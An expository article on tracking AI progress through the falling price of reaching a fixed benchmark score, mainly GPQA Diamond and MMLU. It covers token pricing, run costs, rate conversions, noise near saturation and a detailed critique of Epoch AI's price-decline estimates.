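# The falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score as a measure of AI progress

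## Benchmark ceilings and the idea of pricing a fixed score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. The usual way to chart progress is to plot the best score against the date, but this stops working once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Another way is to choose a score and track the cost of reaching it over time. Most of the evidence on this cost concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply.

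### Two benchmarks and where they stop

Two benchmarks appear often in work on cost. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the older and broader one. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Many of the questions came from free practice material for real exams, such as the US medical licensing test. The team kept 14,079 questions for the test and used the rest for examples and tuning. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, making an educated guess where it had no exam statistics. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the smaller versions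 scored at chance.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is narrower and much harder. David Rein and seven colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write its 448 questions, again with four options each. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people scored. Skilled people from other fields got 34% after more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access, which explains the "Google-proof" in the name. Experts in the right field got 65%, or 74% after correcting for mistakes they spotted in retrospect.

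GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that most studies now use. It includes questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. Guessing earns 25%. An expert score for Diamond is hard to define because the questions were selected partly on whether experts got them right. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses 81.2%. Some leaderboards list the 65% expert score next to Diamond, but that figure is for the full set of 448 questions.

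MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, are both saturated in the sense Stanford HAI uses: scores have risen so high that the tests can no longer distinguish between models. MMLU reached this point first. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large consortium of question writers, notes that models now exceed 90% on MMLU, which is above the estimated score for experts. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, and by early 2026 its top 15 models were within about four points of each other.

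GPQA Diamond took longer. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% in late 2024 and was, according to Stanford HAI, the first model to pass the expert figure. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of September 2026, OpenAI reported 96.0% for its new flagship model, or about eight wrong answers. An independent test, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, gave 96.3%. The best score rose by about 55 points in the first 21 months or so and by about 8 in the next 21. OpenAI's comparison puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, less than two questions behind Astra. On a test this short, chance alone can shift a score near 95% by more than that.

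In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and tracks trends in AI, called GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which had reached 138 entries, and no longer runs the test on new models.

The real ceiling may also be below 100%, because some questions have a wrong answer key or no correct option. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine benchmarks with rates of invalid questions from 2% on a mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. But its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which suggests that these are shares of the 50 questions a statistical method found most suspicious, so the rates for whole tests may well be lower.

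A flat score curve hides two different things. One is ability that the test doesn't measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks done on a computer's command line, OpenAI reports scores of 22.4% and 64.6% for the same two models. Tracking the price of GPQA answers would not reveal that difference.

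Models with the same score can have very different prices. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model from OpenAI, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, both score 91.67% on Vals AI's leaderboard, but Luna's list prices are exactly one tenth of Gemini 3 Pro's.

### Tokens, prices and the cost of a run

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They quote separate prices per million tokens for input (the text the customer sends) and output (the text the model writes), and output nearly always costs more. GPT-6 Astra's standard prices are $10 for input and $50 for output. Text stored from an earlier request is priced differently, and a fast mode costs twice as much.

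To get one number out of this, researchers usually take a weighted average with three parts input to one part output:

price per token = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 at $5 and $15, comes to $7.50 per million tokens by this formula. Astra comes to $20. Four models on Vals AI's list share the score of 91.67%, and the formula separates them like this:

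| Model | Input price | Output price | 3:1 weighted price | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.45 | 54 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $4.50 | 61 seconds |
| GPT 5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $4.81 | 173 seconds |
| GPT 5.4 (extra-high effort) | $2.50 | $15.00 | $5.63 | 203 seconds |

The last column suggests that price per token doesn't capture the full cost, which also depends on how much a model writes. GPT 5.4's weighted price is a quarter higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but GPT 5.4 took more than three times as long to respond. Response time is only a rough guide to how much a model wrote, because providers run their models at different speeds.

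The amount varies greatly, mostly because of reasoning models. A reasoning model writes long intermediate working before its answer, and the customer pays for both. Many of these models have a reasoning-effort setting, such as "high" or "max", that controls how much working they do. The price per token is usually the same at every setting.

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose two models both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, for a weighted price of $4. Each reads a 300-token question. One writes 500 tokens, enough for a short explanation and an answer, and the other writes 10,000. The first model's response costs just over half a cent and the second's about ten cents. Over the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the totals are $1.11 and $19.92, an 18-fold difference despite identical token prices. The 3:1 weighting of input to output is also far from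 actual usage here, since the second model writes 33 tokens for every one it reads.

Run cost accounts for this. It is the number of tokens a model uses to complete a whole benchmark, multiplied by their prices. Artificial Analysis reports this cost per question and splits it into input, stored text, reasoning and answer.

Vals AI's leaderboard has real pairs of this kind. xAI's Grok 4 Fast costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, with or without reasoning. It scored 85.35% in 21 seconds with reasoning and 62.12% in under 4 seconds without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 went from 79.55% in 14 seconds to 85.86% in well over two minutes, also at the same price. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored five points lower with its thinking mode on. On Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at its "xhigh"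 setting and 96.1% at "max", a difference of less than one question out of 198.

Effort settings also make it hard to price a published score. OpenAI's comparison lists each model's highest score at any effort setting. The 96.0% is a real result, but the table doesn't show which setting produced it or how many tokens it took.

### The proposal

One way to measure AI progress is to fix a score on a benchmark, usually that of a well-known model, and track the price of the cheapest model on sale that does at least that well. The price can be per token or for the whole run. Epoch AI has done this with GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond. In March 2023 the only model that could reach that score was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. The price fell to $15 with GPT-4 Turbo that November, $6 with Mistral Large in February 2024, $0.50 with Claude 3 Haiku a week later, $0.13 with Gemini 1.5 Flash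 in May, and $0.12 with Microsoft's Phi 4 in December. Because the score is fixed, its price can keep falling after the best models have reached the benchmark's ceiling.

The chosen score is a minimum, so later models in such a series are often better than the one that set it. Phi 4, for example, scored 53%, above the 33% minimum. A buyer in December 2024 got a much stronger model than GPT-4 for a fraction of the price, but the series records only the drop in price.

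The choice of score affects what its price means. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions, so a score of 33% is about 65 right answers, where guessing would give about 50. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 33% means that it knows roughly 11% of the answers. The price of reaching 33% is therefore the price of doing slightly but noticeably better than chance at graduate science, which is weaker performance than most people picture when they hear "GPT-4-level".

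Small differences in testing can also change the price record. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives GPT-4's original score as 39%, six points above Epoch AI's figure. Such gaps are common because evaluators word their prompts differently and some include worked examples. With a threshold of 39%, neither Mistral Large, at 36%, nor Claude 3 Haiku, at 33%, would qualify, and the series would lose its steepest single step, the fall to $0.50 in March 2024.

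### Yearly factors, log rates and halving times

Studies of falling cost report their results in different units. The most common is the annual reduction factor: 10x a year means that the price at the end of a year is one tenth of the price at the start. Economists tend to prefer the log rate, which is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the price, or equivalently the natural logarithm of the factor. The halving time is how long the price takes to fall by half, if it falls at a steady rate. With F for the yearly factor, the conversions are:

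log rate = ln F

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln F

| Yearly factor | Log rate | Halving time | Fall in one year | What a $10 run costs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 80% | $2.00 |
| 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 90% | $1.00 |
| 13x | 2.56 | 3.2 months | 92% | $0.77 |
| 40x | 3.69 | 2.3 months | 97.5% | $0.25 |

Percentages understate the differences between fast price declines. A price that falls 10x a year drops by 90%, and one that falls 40x drops by 97.5%, but after two years a $10 run costs ten cents at the first rate and well under one cent at the second. Factors exaggerate the differences. Epoch AI's published rates run from 9x to 900x a year, a hundredfold range, but their natural logs are 2.20 and 6.80, so on a log scale the fastest price fell about three times as fast as the slowest.

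Log rates are also easier to read when the decline is slow. A log rate of 0.51 a year means the cost falls by 40% a year, a factor of 1.67, and halves roughly every 16 months.

All of these units convert the change over a study's period into a yearly rate. A price that went from $8 to $2 in six months halved twice, which is a rate of 16x a year, even if the price then stayed at $2. The shorter the period, the more a single price cut or new model can change the result.

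## Why a price can keep moving when a score cannot, and where the argument stops

A yearly factor is only worth calculating if the price keeps changing after the scores have flattened out. The reason to expect this is mostly arithmetic. A score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so it can't go above 1, and a model that answers 198 out of 198 questions correctly can't score any higher. A price can't go below zero, but a price that falls by the same proportion every year never reaches zero. Its logarithm drops by the same amount each year and has no lower limit.

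Suppose three models come out a year apart, and each answers 190 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, a score of 96%. Running the whole test costs $100 with model A, $20 with model B and $4 with model C. A chart of the scores is a flat line. The natural logs of the costs are 4.6, 3.0 and 1.4, which form a straight line falling by 1.6 a year, so the cost drops by a factor of 5 each year. After two more years at that rate, the test would cost 16 cents to run.

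Real models sometimes come close to this pattern. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one interface, runs GPQA Diamond itself and publishes the average cost per question. In its results of 22 October 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, scored 94.5% at 20 cents a question. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 94.4% at 11 cents, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94.4% at 2.1 cents. For all 198 questions, that is about $40, $22 and $4. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a chart of record scores would omit the two later models because neither beat the February score.

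The logarithm isn't really what makes the difference, because researchers can put scores on an unlimited scale too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes one in a 2026 note on metrics of agent ability. It counts "nines of reliability", so 90% correct is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three:

nines = −log10(1 − score)

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, the logit, which is ln(score / (1 − score)). Neither scale helps much when models have few questions left to get wrong. On GPQA Diamond, 190 right answers come to 1.4 nines, 197 come to 2.3, and 198 come to infinity. The scale spreads the last few possible scores further apart but doesn't add new ones. A price keeps moving because it also measures the resources a model uses to get its answers, and those still have room to change.

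### Spending-to-score curves

METR's note has a formal version of this. Each model has a curve, s(x), which is the score it gets with spending x. The spending can be money, tokens or time. Reading the curve the other way round gives the cost of a score t:

cost of score t = the smallest x for which s(x) is at least t

METR writes this cost as the inverse function s⁻¹(t). The price of a fixed score is the lowest such cost among the models on sale.

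Some curves rise quickly and then go flat, so extra spending hardly changes the score. For these, METR considers the plain score good enough, provided the tester spent a reasonable amount. Other curves keep climbing. METR cites earlier research on AlphaCode, DeepMind's code-writing system, which solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. Any single score for AlphaCode depends mostly on how much the testers spent, so METR thinks a useful metric has to account for spending.

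Retrying works for code because the tester can run the program and see whether it passes, but multiple-choice science questions have no such check. Brown and colleagues (2024), whom METR cites, found that without automatic checking, the usual ways of choosing among many attempts, such as majority vote, stop helping after several hundred attempts. So GPQA Diamond curves are probably flat near the top. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this, since its "max" setting did no better than "xhigh".

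This makes the price of a near-maximum score very sensitive to the exact threshold. Where a curve is almost level, one more right answer can cost a lot more. On OpenRouter's list, the cheapest model scoring at least 95% costs 6.8 cents a question, the cheapest scoring at least 94% costs 2.1 cents, and the cheapest scoring at least 92% costs about 0.3 cents. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 92%, a difference of six questions, cuts the price roughly twentyfold.

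METR also explains when one such price would be enough to measure ability. Every new generation would have to shift the whole curve by a single factor, so that a model five times cheaper at 96% was also five times cheaper at 70%. The choice of score would then not matter. The table below continues the made-up example with two possible versions of model C, both of which cost $4 at 96%.

| Score | Model A | Model C, if the whole curve shifts | Model C, if it gains more at the top |
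|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $2 | $0.08 | $1 |
| 90% | $20 | $0.80 | $2 |
| 96% | $100 | $4 | $4 |
| 98% | out of reach | out of reach | $30 |

The price of scoring 96% falls 25-fold in both cases. But in the last column the price of scoring 70% only halves, and a score that model A couldn't reach at any price becomes available for $30. That is arguably the bigger change, and it doesn't show up in the price of scoring 96%.

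METR suspects that real models look more like the last column. It quotes McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who found that the gains between generations came mainly from models completing more tasks, more reliably, and less from efficiency. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who tested AI agents on multi-step cyber attacks, thought both probably contributed.

### The price of light

Economists have priced a fixed service before, most famously light. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, estimated the price of light back to Babylonian times. He chose light because the service people pay for, illumination, has stayed the same while the technology that provides it has changed completely.

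Ordinary price indices struggle with changes in quality. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of passengers who switch from ships to planes and pay twice as much. It makes little sense for inflation statistics to record that the journey has doubled in price, because flying is faster and more convenient. Nordhaus avoided this problem by pricing a single quality, light output, measured in lumens. A candle gives off 13 lumens, so burning one for an hour gives 13 lumen-hours. He found that traditional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early 1800s by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

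Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists his estimates of how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours. In the Paleolithic it took 58 hours, mostly spent gathering wood. It took 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. The 45,000-fold fall from 1800 to 1992 averages only about 1.06x a year, halving every 12 years. A price falling 5x a year, as in the made-up example, would fall that far in less than seven years.

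A fixed benchmark score has some of the advantages that made light a good choice. The 198 questions of GPQA Diamond are the same in 2026 as they were in 2023, and so is the standard of getting 190 of them right. The comparison is weaker in that scores don't add up as lumens do. Two candles give 26 lumens, and a buyer can pay for as many as the room needs, but two models that each score 48% don't make one that scores 96%. We can only count whole runs of the test at a given standard, or count correct answers, as measures of cost per solved task do.

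People also wanted the light itself, but nobody needs the answers to GPQA Diamond, because the question writers already have them. The price of those answers is only interesting if it moves with the price of other work. Two models with the same score may also get different questions wrong. METR tentatively suggests that a pass rate could summarise ability if every task were equally valuable or if the same tasks were hard for all models. Light doesn't raise this problem, since one lumen is as good as another to someone reading. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring a lamp's output.

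A fixed score is closer to a pass mark than to a quantity such as light measured in lumens. The price of reaching it can still be informative, but it is the price of passing one particular test.

### Scores that no model has reached

The price of a fixed score isn't subject to the ceiling on scores, but it has other limits. The first is that the price doesn't exist until some model reaches the score. METR's cost of a score is finite only if the model in question can achieve that score. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, the best result that Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's 33.2%, so the price of 50% was undefined.

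When a model first reaches the target score, the price of reaching it goes from infinite to finite, and no yearly factor can express that change. After that, the falling price measures catch-up progress, meaning cheaper ways of doing what some model has already done. So researchers need the score while a benchmark is still hard, and the price becomes useful later.

### Noise and wrong answer keys near the maximum

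The top models on a saturated test are so close together that chance can decide which of them clears a threshold. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual formula for the uncertainty of that score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 96% on 198 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, or nearly three questions. The top five models on OpenRouter's list are within two points of each other.

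Noise of this size makes the price uncertain and also pushes it down, because the price of a fixed score is the lowest price among the models that reached it. Suppose ten cheap models would each average 94% over many runs, and the threshold is 190 right answers. If every question is an independent draw, each model has about a 15% chance of reaching the threshold in a single run, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 81%. With thirty models it is over 99%. The recorded price of a 96% score would then be the price of a 94% model that passed by chance. As more cheap models come out each year, the recorded price would tend to fall even if none of them were any better than earlier ones.

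This calculation overstates how much a score changes from run to run, because a model that knows an answer will usually get it right every time. OpenRouter reports a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less for most of the leading models it ran repeatedly, though it is 4.1 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Repeated runs remove this kind of luck, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and its comparison with developers' own scores still has a standard error of 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 73.2%. That is close to the 3.1 points the formula gives for a single run at that score. A different set of 198 equally hard questions might have put the models in a different order.

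Test settings add to this. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the average score of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and on how much randomness the testers allowed. With so few questions, even that spread wasn't statistically significant. Scores from different evaluators can vary just as much, as they did for GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 93.4% on Vals AI's leaderboard and 87.7% on OpenRouter's. A researcher who combined the two lists could see the price of reaching 90% drop or jump without any change in the models.

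Setting the threshold a few points below the top score makes the price much less sensitive to an error of a few questions. On OpenRouter's list, the cheapest qualifying model costs about 0.3 cents a question whether the threshold is 88% or 92%.

Errors in the answer key are another reason to avoid setting the fixed score in the last few points. LabIndex, a site that compiles benchmark records, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions, or 16, may be invalid. A model that guessed on those 16 and got everything else right would score about 94%, and several models have now passed that. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which leads OpenRouter's list with 96.5%, missed about seven questions. So either the estimate is too high or the model gave the key's answer on at least nine of the 16 invalid questions. Guessing would produce that many matches less than 1% of the time,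 but a model could do it by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by having seen the key. In either of those cases, the price of reaching 96% would partly be for reproducing errors.

Correcting the answer key causes a different problem. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, this raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A correction like this could move a cheap model from just below a threshold to above it, and the price of that score would fall although no model had changed. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to regrade the old models and recalculate the price from the beginning.

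### Floors under the price

The logarithm of a price has no lower limit, but a seller's costs do, because somebody has to pay for the hardware that processes the question and generates at least a short answer. Gundlach and colleagues expect the prices of open-weight models to be close to this cost, because any company can run them and a seller with a large markup would lose customers. Once competition has removed the markup, the price can fall only as fast as hardware gets cheaper or models need less computing per answer.

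Free offers have to be left out of the calculation because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a log-price chart could not continue past a single free model. Gundlach and colleagues removed models listed at $0 from their price data and believe these were generally promotions.

For tasks that involve more than answering questions, tokens may not be the main cost. METR points out that spending should ideally include everything needed to get the result, such as the cost of running an experiment when the task is to optimise something. If an agent needs $5 of computer time to test its work, the task will cost at least $5 however cheap the model becomes.

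Light has a floor of this kind too. Over about a century, electric bulbs improved from 2.6 lumens per watt to about 68 in the compact fluorescents of 1992. By the definition of the lumen, no lamp can produce more than about 683 lumens per watt, so efficiency could improve by at most another factor of ten. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a study of lighting in the United Kingdom, found that light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, but it warns against relying too heavily on past trends in long-run forecasts of energy use.

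Further price falls can stop mattering to the buyer well before the price reaches its floor. The cheapest model above 84% on OpenRouter's list costs about a tenth of a cent per question, or 20 cents for the whole test. Another tenfold fall would look as steep as any other on a log chart but would save a tester only 18 cents. It would matter more to a company that sends millions of similar questions a day.

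### Falls at different scores

A tenfold fall in the price of scoring 50% and a tenfold fall in the price of scoring 90% both leave a buyer paying a tenth as much, but there is no way to say how much progress one represents relative to the other. This matters because prices can fall at very different rates at different score levels. Gundlach and colleagues found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 a year for the lowest-scoring group.

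Averaging doesn't solve this. The ordinary average of 31 and 1.7 is about 16, while the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, is about 7. Both averages would be different if the researchers had drawn the group boundaries elsewhere.

The logit scale gives scores a kind of common unit, on which going from 50% to 73% is the same distance as going from 90% to 96%. Gundlach and colleagues chose it because earlier research suggested that scores follow a logistic curve as computing increases. That is a reasonable basis for fitting a trend, but it doesn't show that the two steps are equally valuable. METR notes that the same five-point gain can be much more valuable at the top of the scale, where it removes the last errors, than near the middle. With the last errors gone, a user might no longer have to check every answer.

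### Tests that evaluators stop running

Tracking the price of a fixed score also requires someone to keep giving the test to new models, and evaluators tend to drop a test once it is saturated. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. It called the test "exceptional" but gave saturation as the reason. Earlier in the year it had dropped MMLU-Pro and two other well-known tests, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported. By November, GPQA Diamond was missing even from the list of additional tests in Artificial Analysis' published methodology.

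Some organizations still run GPQA Diamond. LLM Reference, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a run of Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. OpenRouter keeps running the test because a sudden bad score from a model that normally does well probably means something is wrong with the provider's service. A full run on a strong model costs about $4, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

The choice of which models to test is a bigger problem. A price series needs results for new cheap models, but Epoch AI says its top priority is tracking the state of the art, so it concentrates on leading releases from the main companies. Once nobody tests the cheap models, the last recorded price is only an upper limit on the lowest available price, and only while that model stays on sale. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some old models became more expensive when low-cost platforms stopped offering them, and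 excluded those increases from their analysis.

When a threshold is high, testing may end soon after the first model reaches it. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the first model to reach 95% on GPQA Diamond was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026, at a weighted price of $4.50 per million tokens. The only other model to pass 95% was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $8. By September, Vals AI had archived the test, and the price of reaching 95% had not fallen.

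## Price per token for models that reach a given score

The easiest cost series to build tracks the list price per token, without accounting for how many tokens a model uses. It requires only old price lists and published scores, so studies using this method came first and produced the most widely repeated rates of decline.

### Tenfold a year

The early popular figure comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For each month, Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model that reached an MMLU score of 42 and the cheapest that reached 83. He took old prices from the Internet Archive and averaged the input and output prices. To keep the search manageable, he considered only OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and Meta's open-weight Llama models.

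When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the hosting company Together.ai was selling Llama 3.2 3B, which also scored 42, for $0.06 per million tokens. That is a thousandfold drop, or 10x a year. By then, the price of scoring 83 had fallen by a factor of about 62 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 12x a year.

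Appenzeller listed several weaknesses in his analysis. MMLU questions may have been in the models' training data, which would make a cheap model look better than it is. Some of his scores came from tests that put worked examples in the prompt. Cheaper models may also have existed outside the three families he searched, in which case the true price was lower than the one he reported. He expected prices to keep falling but thought they might fall more slowly.

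### How Epoch AI measured the fall

Epoch AI's study, by Ben Cottier and three colleagues, followed in March 2025. It uses six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder MATH level 5), the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots and the results give each model a rating like a chess player's. The team worked in five steps:

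1. It collected list prices and weighted them 3:1 between input and output. If a developer sold its own model, the team used the developer's price. For models that only other companies hosted, such as Llama, it used the median price. A later price change counted as a new entry with its own date.
2. On each benchmark, it found every model that beat all earlier ones and used that model's score as a threshold.
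3. For each threshold, it went through the qualifying models in order of release and kept each one that was cheaper than all those before it.
4. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time.
5. It discarded any threshold with fewer than four prices.

With t in years and b as the log rate, the fitted line is:

ln(price) = a − b × t

The team preferred this to a straight line through the prices themselves because it fitted the data much better.

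Prices fell by a median of 50x a year across Epoch AI's 21 series. The slowest fall was 9x a year, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, and the fastest was 900x a year, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI removed all prices from before January 2024, the median rose to 200x. It took this as a sign that price falls had sped up across the board, but warned that the fastest rates were also the newest and might not last.

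### GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond

The series for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond illustrates the fit. The last column is the fitted line's price on each date.

| Date | Cheapest model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
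| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

From the first price to the last, the cost fell by a factor of 312 in 21 months, or about 27x a year. The fitted line gives a steeper drop of about 40x a year because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

The best fit to all six prices falls more steeply than a straight line from GPT-4 to Phi 4 because of the four prices in between. That line would pass through about $4.50 in November 2023 and $0.84 in May 2024. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large were priced far above it, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash far below it.

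Neither rate describes the drop very well, because the price fell in steps. It went from $15 to $0.13 in about six months and then hardly changed for the next seven. Repeating the fit on the four prices from 2024 gives a decline of about 25x a year, so this series slowed in the period when Epoch AI's median sped up.

The starting score is also partly an assumption. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used the score of the June 2023 version, which had performed about the same on many other tests.

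### How a 63-fold fall becomes 900x a year

Epoch AI's study uses four score thresholds on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI published the rates of price decline for two of them, 40x and 900x per year. The other two rates come from repeating its fit on the prices it published.

| Score to reach | Set by | First price | Last price | Total fall | Time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $0.12 | 312x | 21 months | 40x |
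| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $0.12 | 125x | 13 months | 47x |
| 53% | GPT-4o | $7.50 | $0.12 | 63x | 7 months | 900x |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 | $0.18 | 33x | 7.5 months | 250x |

The first three series all end with Phi 4 at $0.12, so the difference between 47x and 900x comes entirely from where they start and which models lie in between. The price of scoring 53% fell 63-fold in seven months, which the fit converts to a yearly rate of 900x.

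The two thresholds, 50% and 53%, are also only about one standard error apart on Epoch AI's own GPQA Diamond runs.

The rate of 900x a year depends on Phi 4 more than on anything else. Phi 4 scored 53%, exactly the threshold, so one or two more wrong answers on the 198-question test would have disqualified it. The next cheaper models to qualify would then have been DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48 in late December 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 in February 2025. Fitting the line to that series gives about 150x a year instead of 900x.

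The same few models also determine most of the other series. The study's 21 series draw on only 36 distinct prices, and three cheap models (Phi 4, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are the last entry in 19 of the series. The median is therefore closer to a few price cuts counted many times than to 21 separate observations, which makes it much less reliable than the range. The wide range of rates is still informative because it shows how much the estimated rate depends on the choice of test and score.

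### Cheap models that beat the threshold

Phi 4 scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, where the threshold was 33%, and 65% on MATH level 5, where the threshold was 23%. No weaker qualifying model in the data cost less than Phi 4's $0.12, so in December 2024 the price of reaching 33%, 50% or 53% on GPQA Diamond was the same. A threshold series can't show a price difference between score levels when one model is the cheapest to reach all of them.

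Contamination can make the fall in price look larger than it is. Epoch AI warns that developers may train on benchmark questions by accident, or use their knowledge of a benchmark to guide training, and that the second practice seems to have become more common since 2024. Either would let a small, cheap model reach a score without being as capable as the older model that first reached it.

Chatbot Arena gives a rough check, because its ratings come from people's own questions and have no fixed answer key. Phi 4 matched or beat both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, but its Chatbot Arena rating was below GPT-4 Turbo's, so it appears in neither model's price series there. This isn't evidence of contamination, since people judging chatbots may care about style and languages that a science test doesn't cover. It does mean that Phi 4 was a cheap replacement for GPT-4o on GPQA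 Diamond and MATH-500 but not on Chatbot Arena. By the same fits, the price of GPT-4o's level of performance fell by a factor of about 900 a year on GPQA Diamond, 700 on MATH-500 and 180 on Chatbot Arena.

The meaning of "GPT-4 level" depends on the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 fell about 16x a year on MMLU, 40x on GPQA Diamond and nearly 80x on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's 86% on MMLU was hard for small models to match, while its 33% on GPQA Diamond was easy.

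### Starting prices and wrong dates

Every series starts with a model that has just set a record. No other model on sale can match it, so the seller can charge a premium, and some of the later fall in price is that premium disappearing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, compared prices across providers in *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) and estimated that many proprietary models sell at a substantial markup. Epoch AI accepted that shrinking margins might explain some of the fall but found no clear evidence of it.

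Removing the first price doesn't solve the problem. Without GPT-4's $37.50, the fitted rate of price decline for a score of 33% on GPQA Diamond rises to about 76x a year, because the steep drop in early 2024 then makes up more of a shorter period. GPT-4 Turbo's price probably included a premium too.

Some prices in Epoch AI's table also have dates that are too early. The table lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 from its launch in May 2024, but Google didn't cut the price to $0.13 until 12 August. According to Neowin's *Google slashes Gemini 1.5 Flash prices, igniting LLM price war* (2024), the launch prices were $0.35 for input and $1.05 for output, or about $0.53 with 3:1 weighting. That was more than Claude 3 Haiku's $0.50, so Flash wouldn't have entered the GPQA Diamond series in May. Moving Flash to August barely changes the fitted rate for the 33% threshold.

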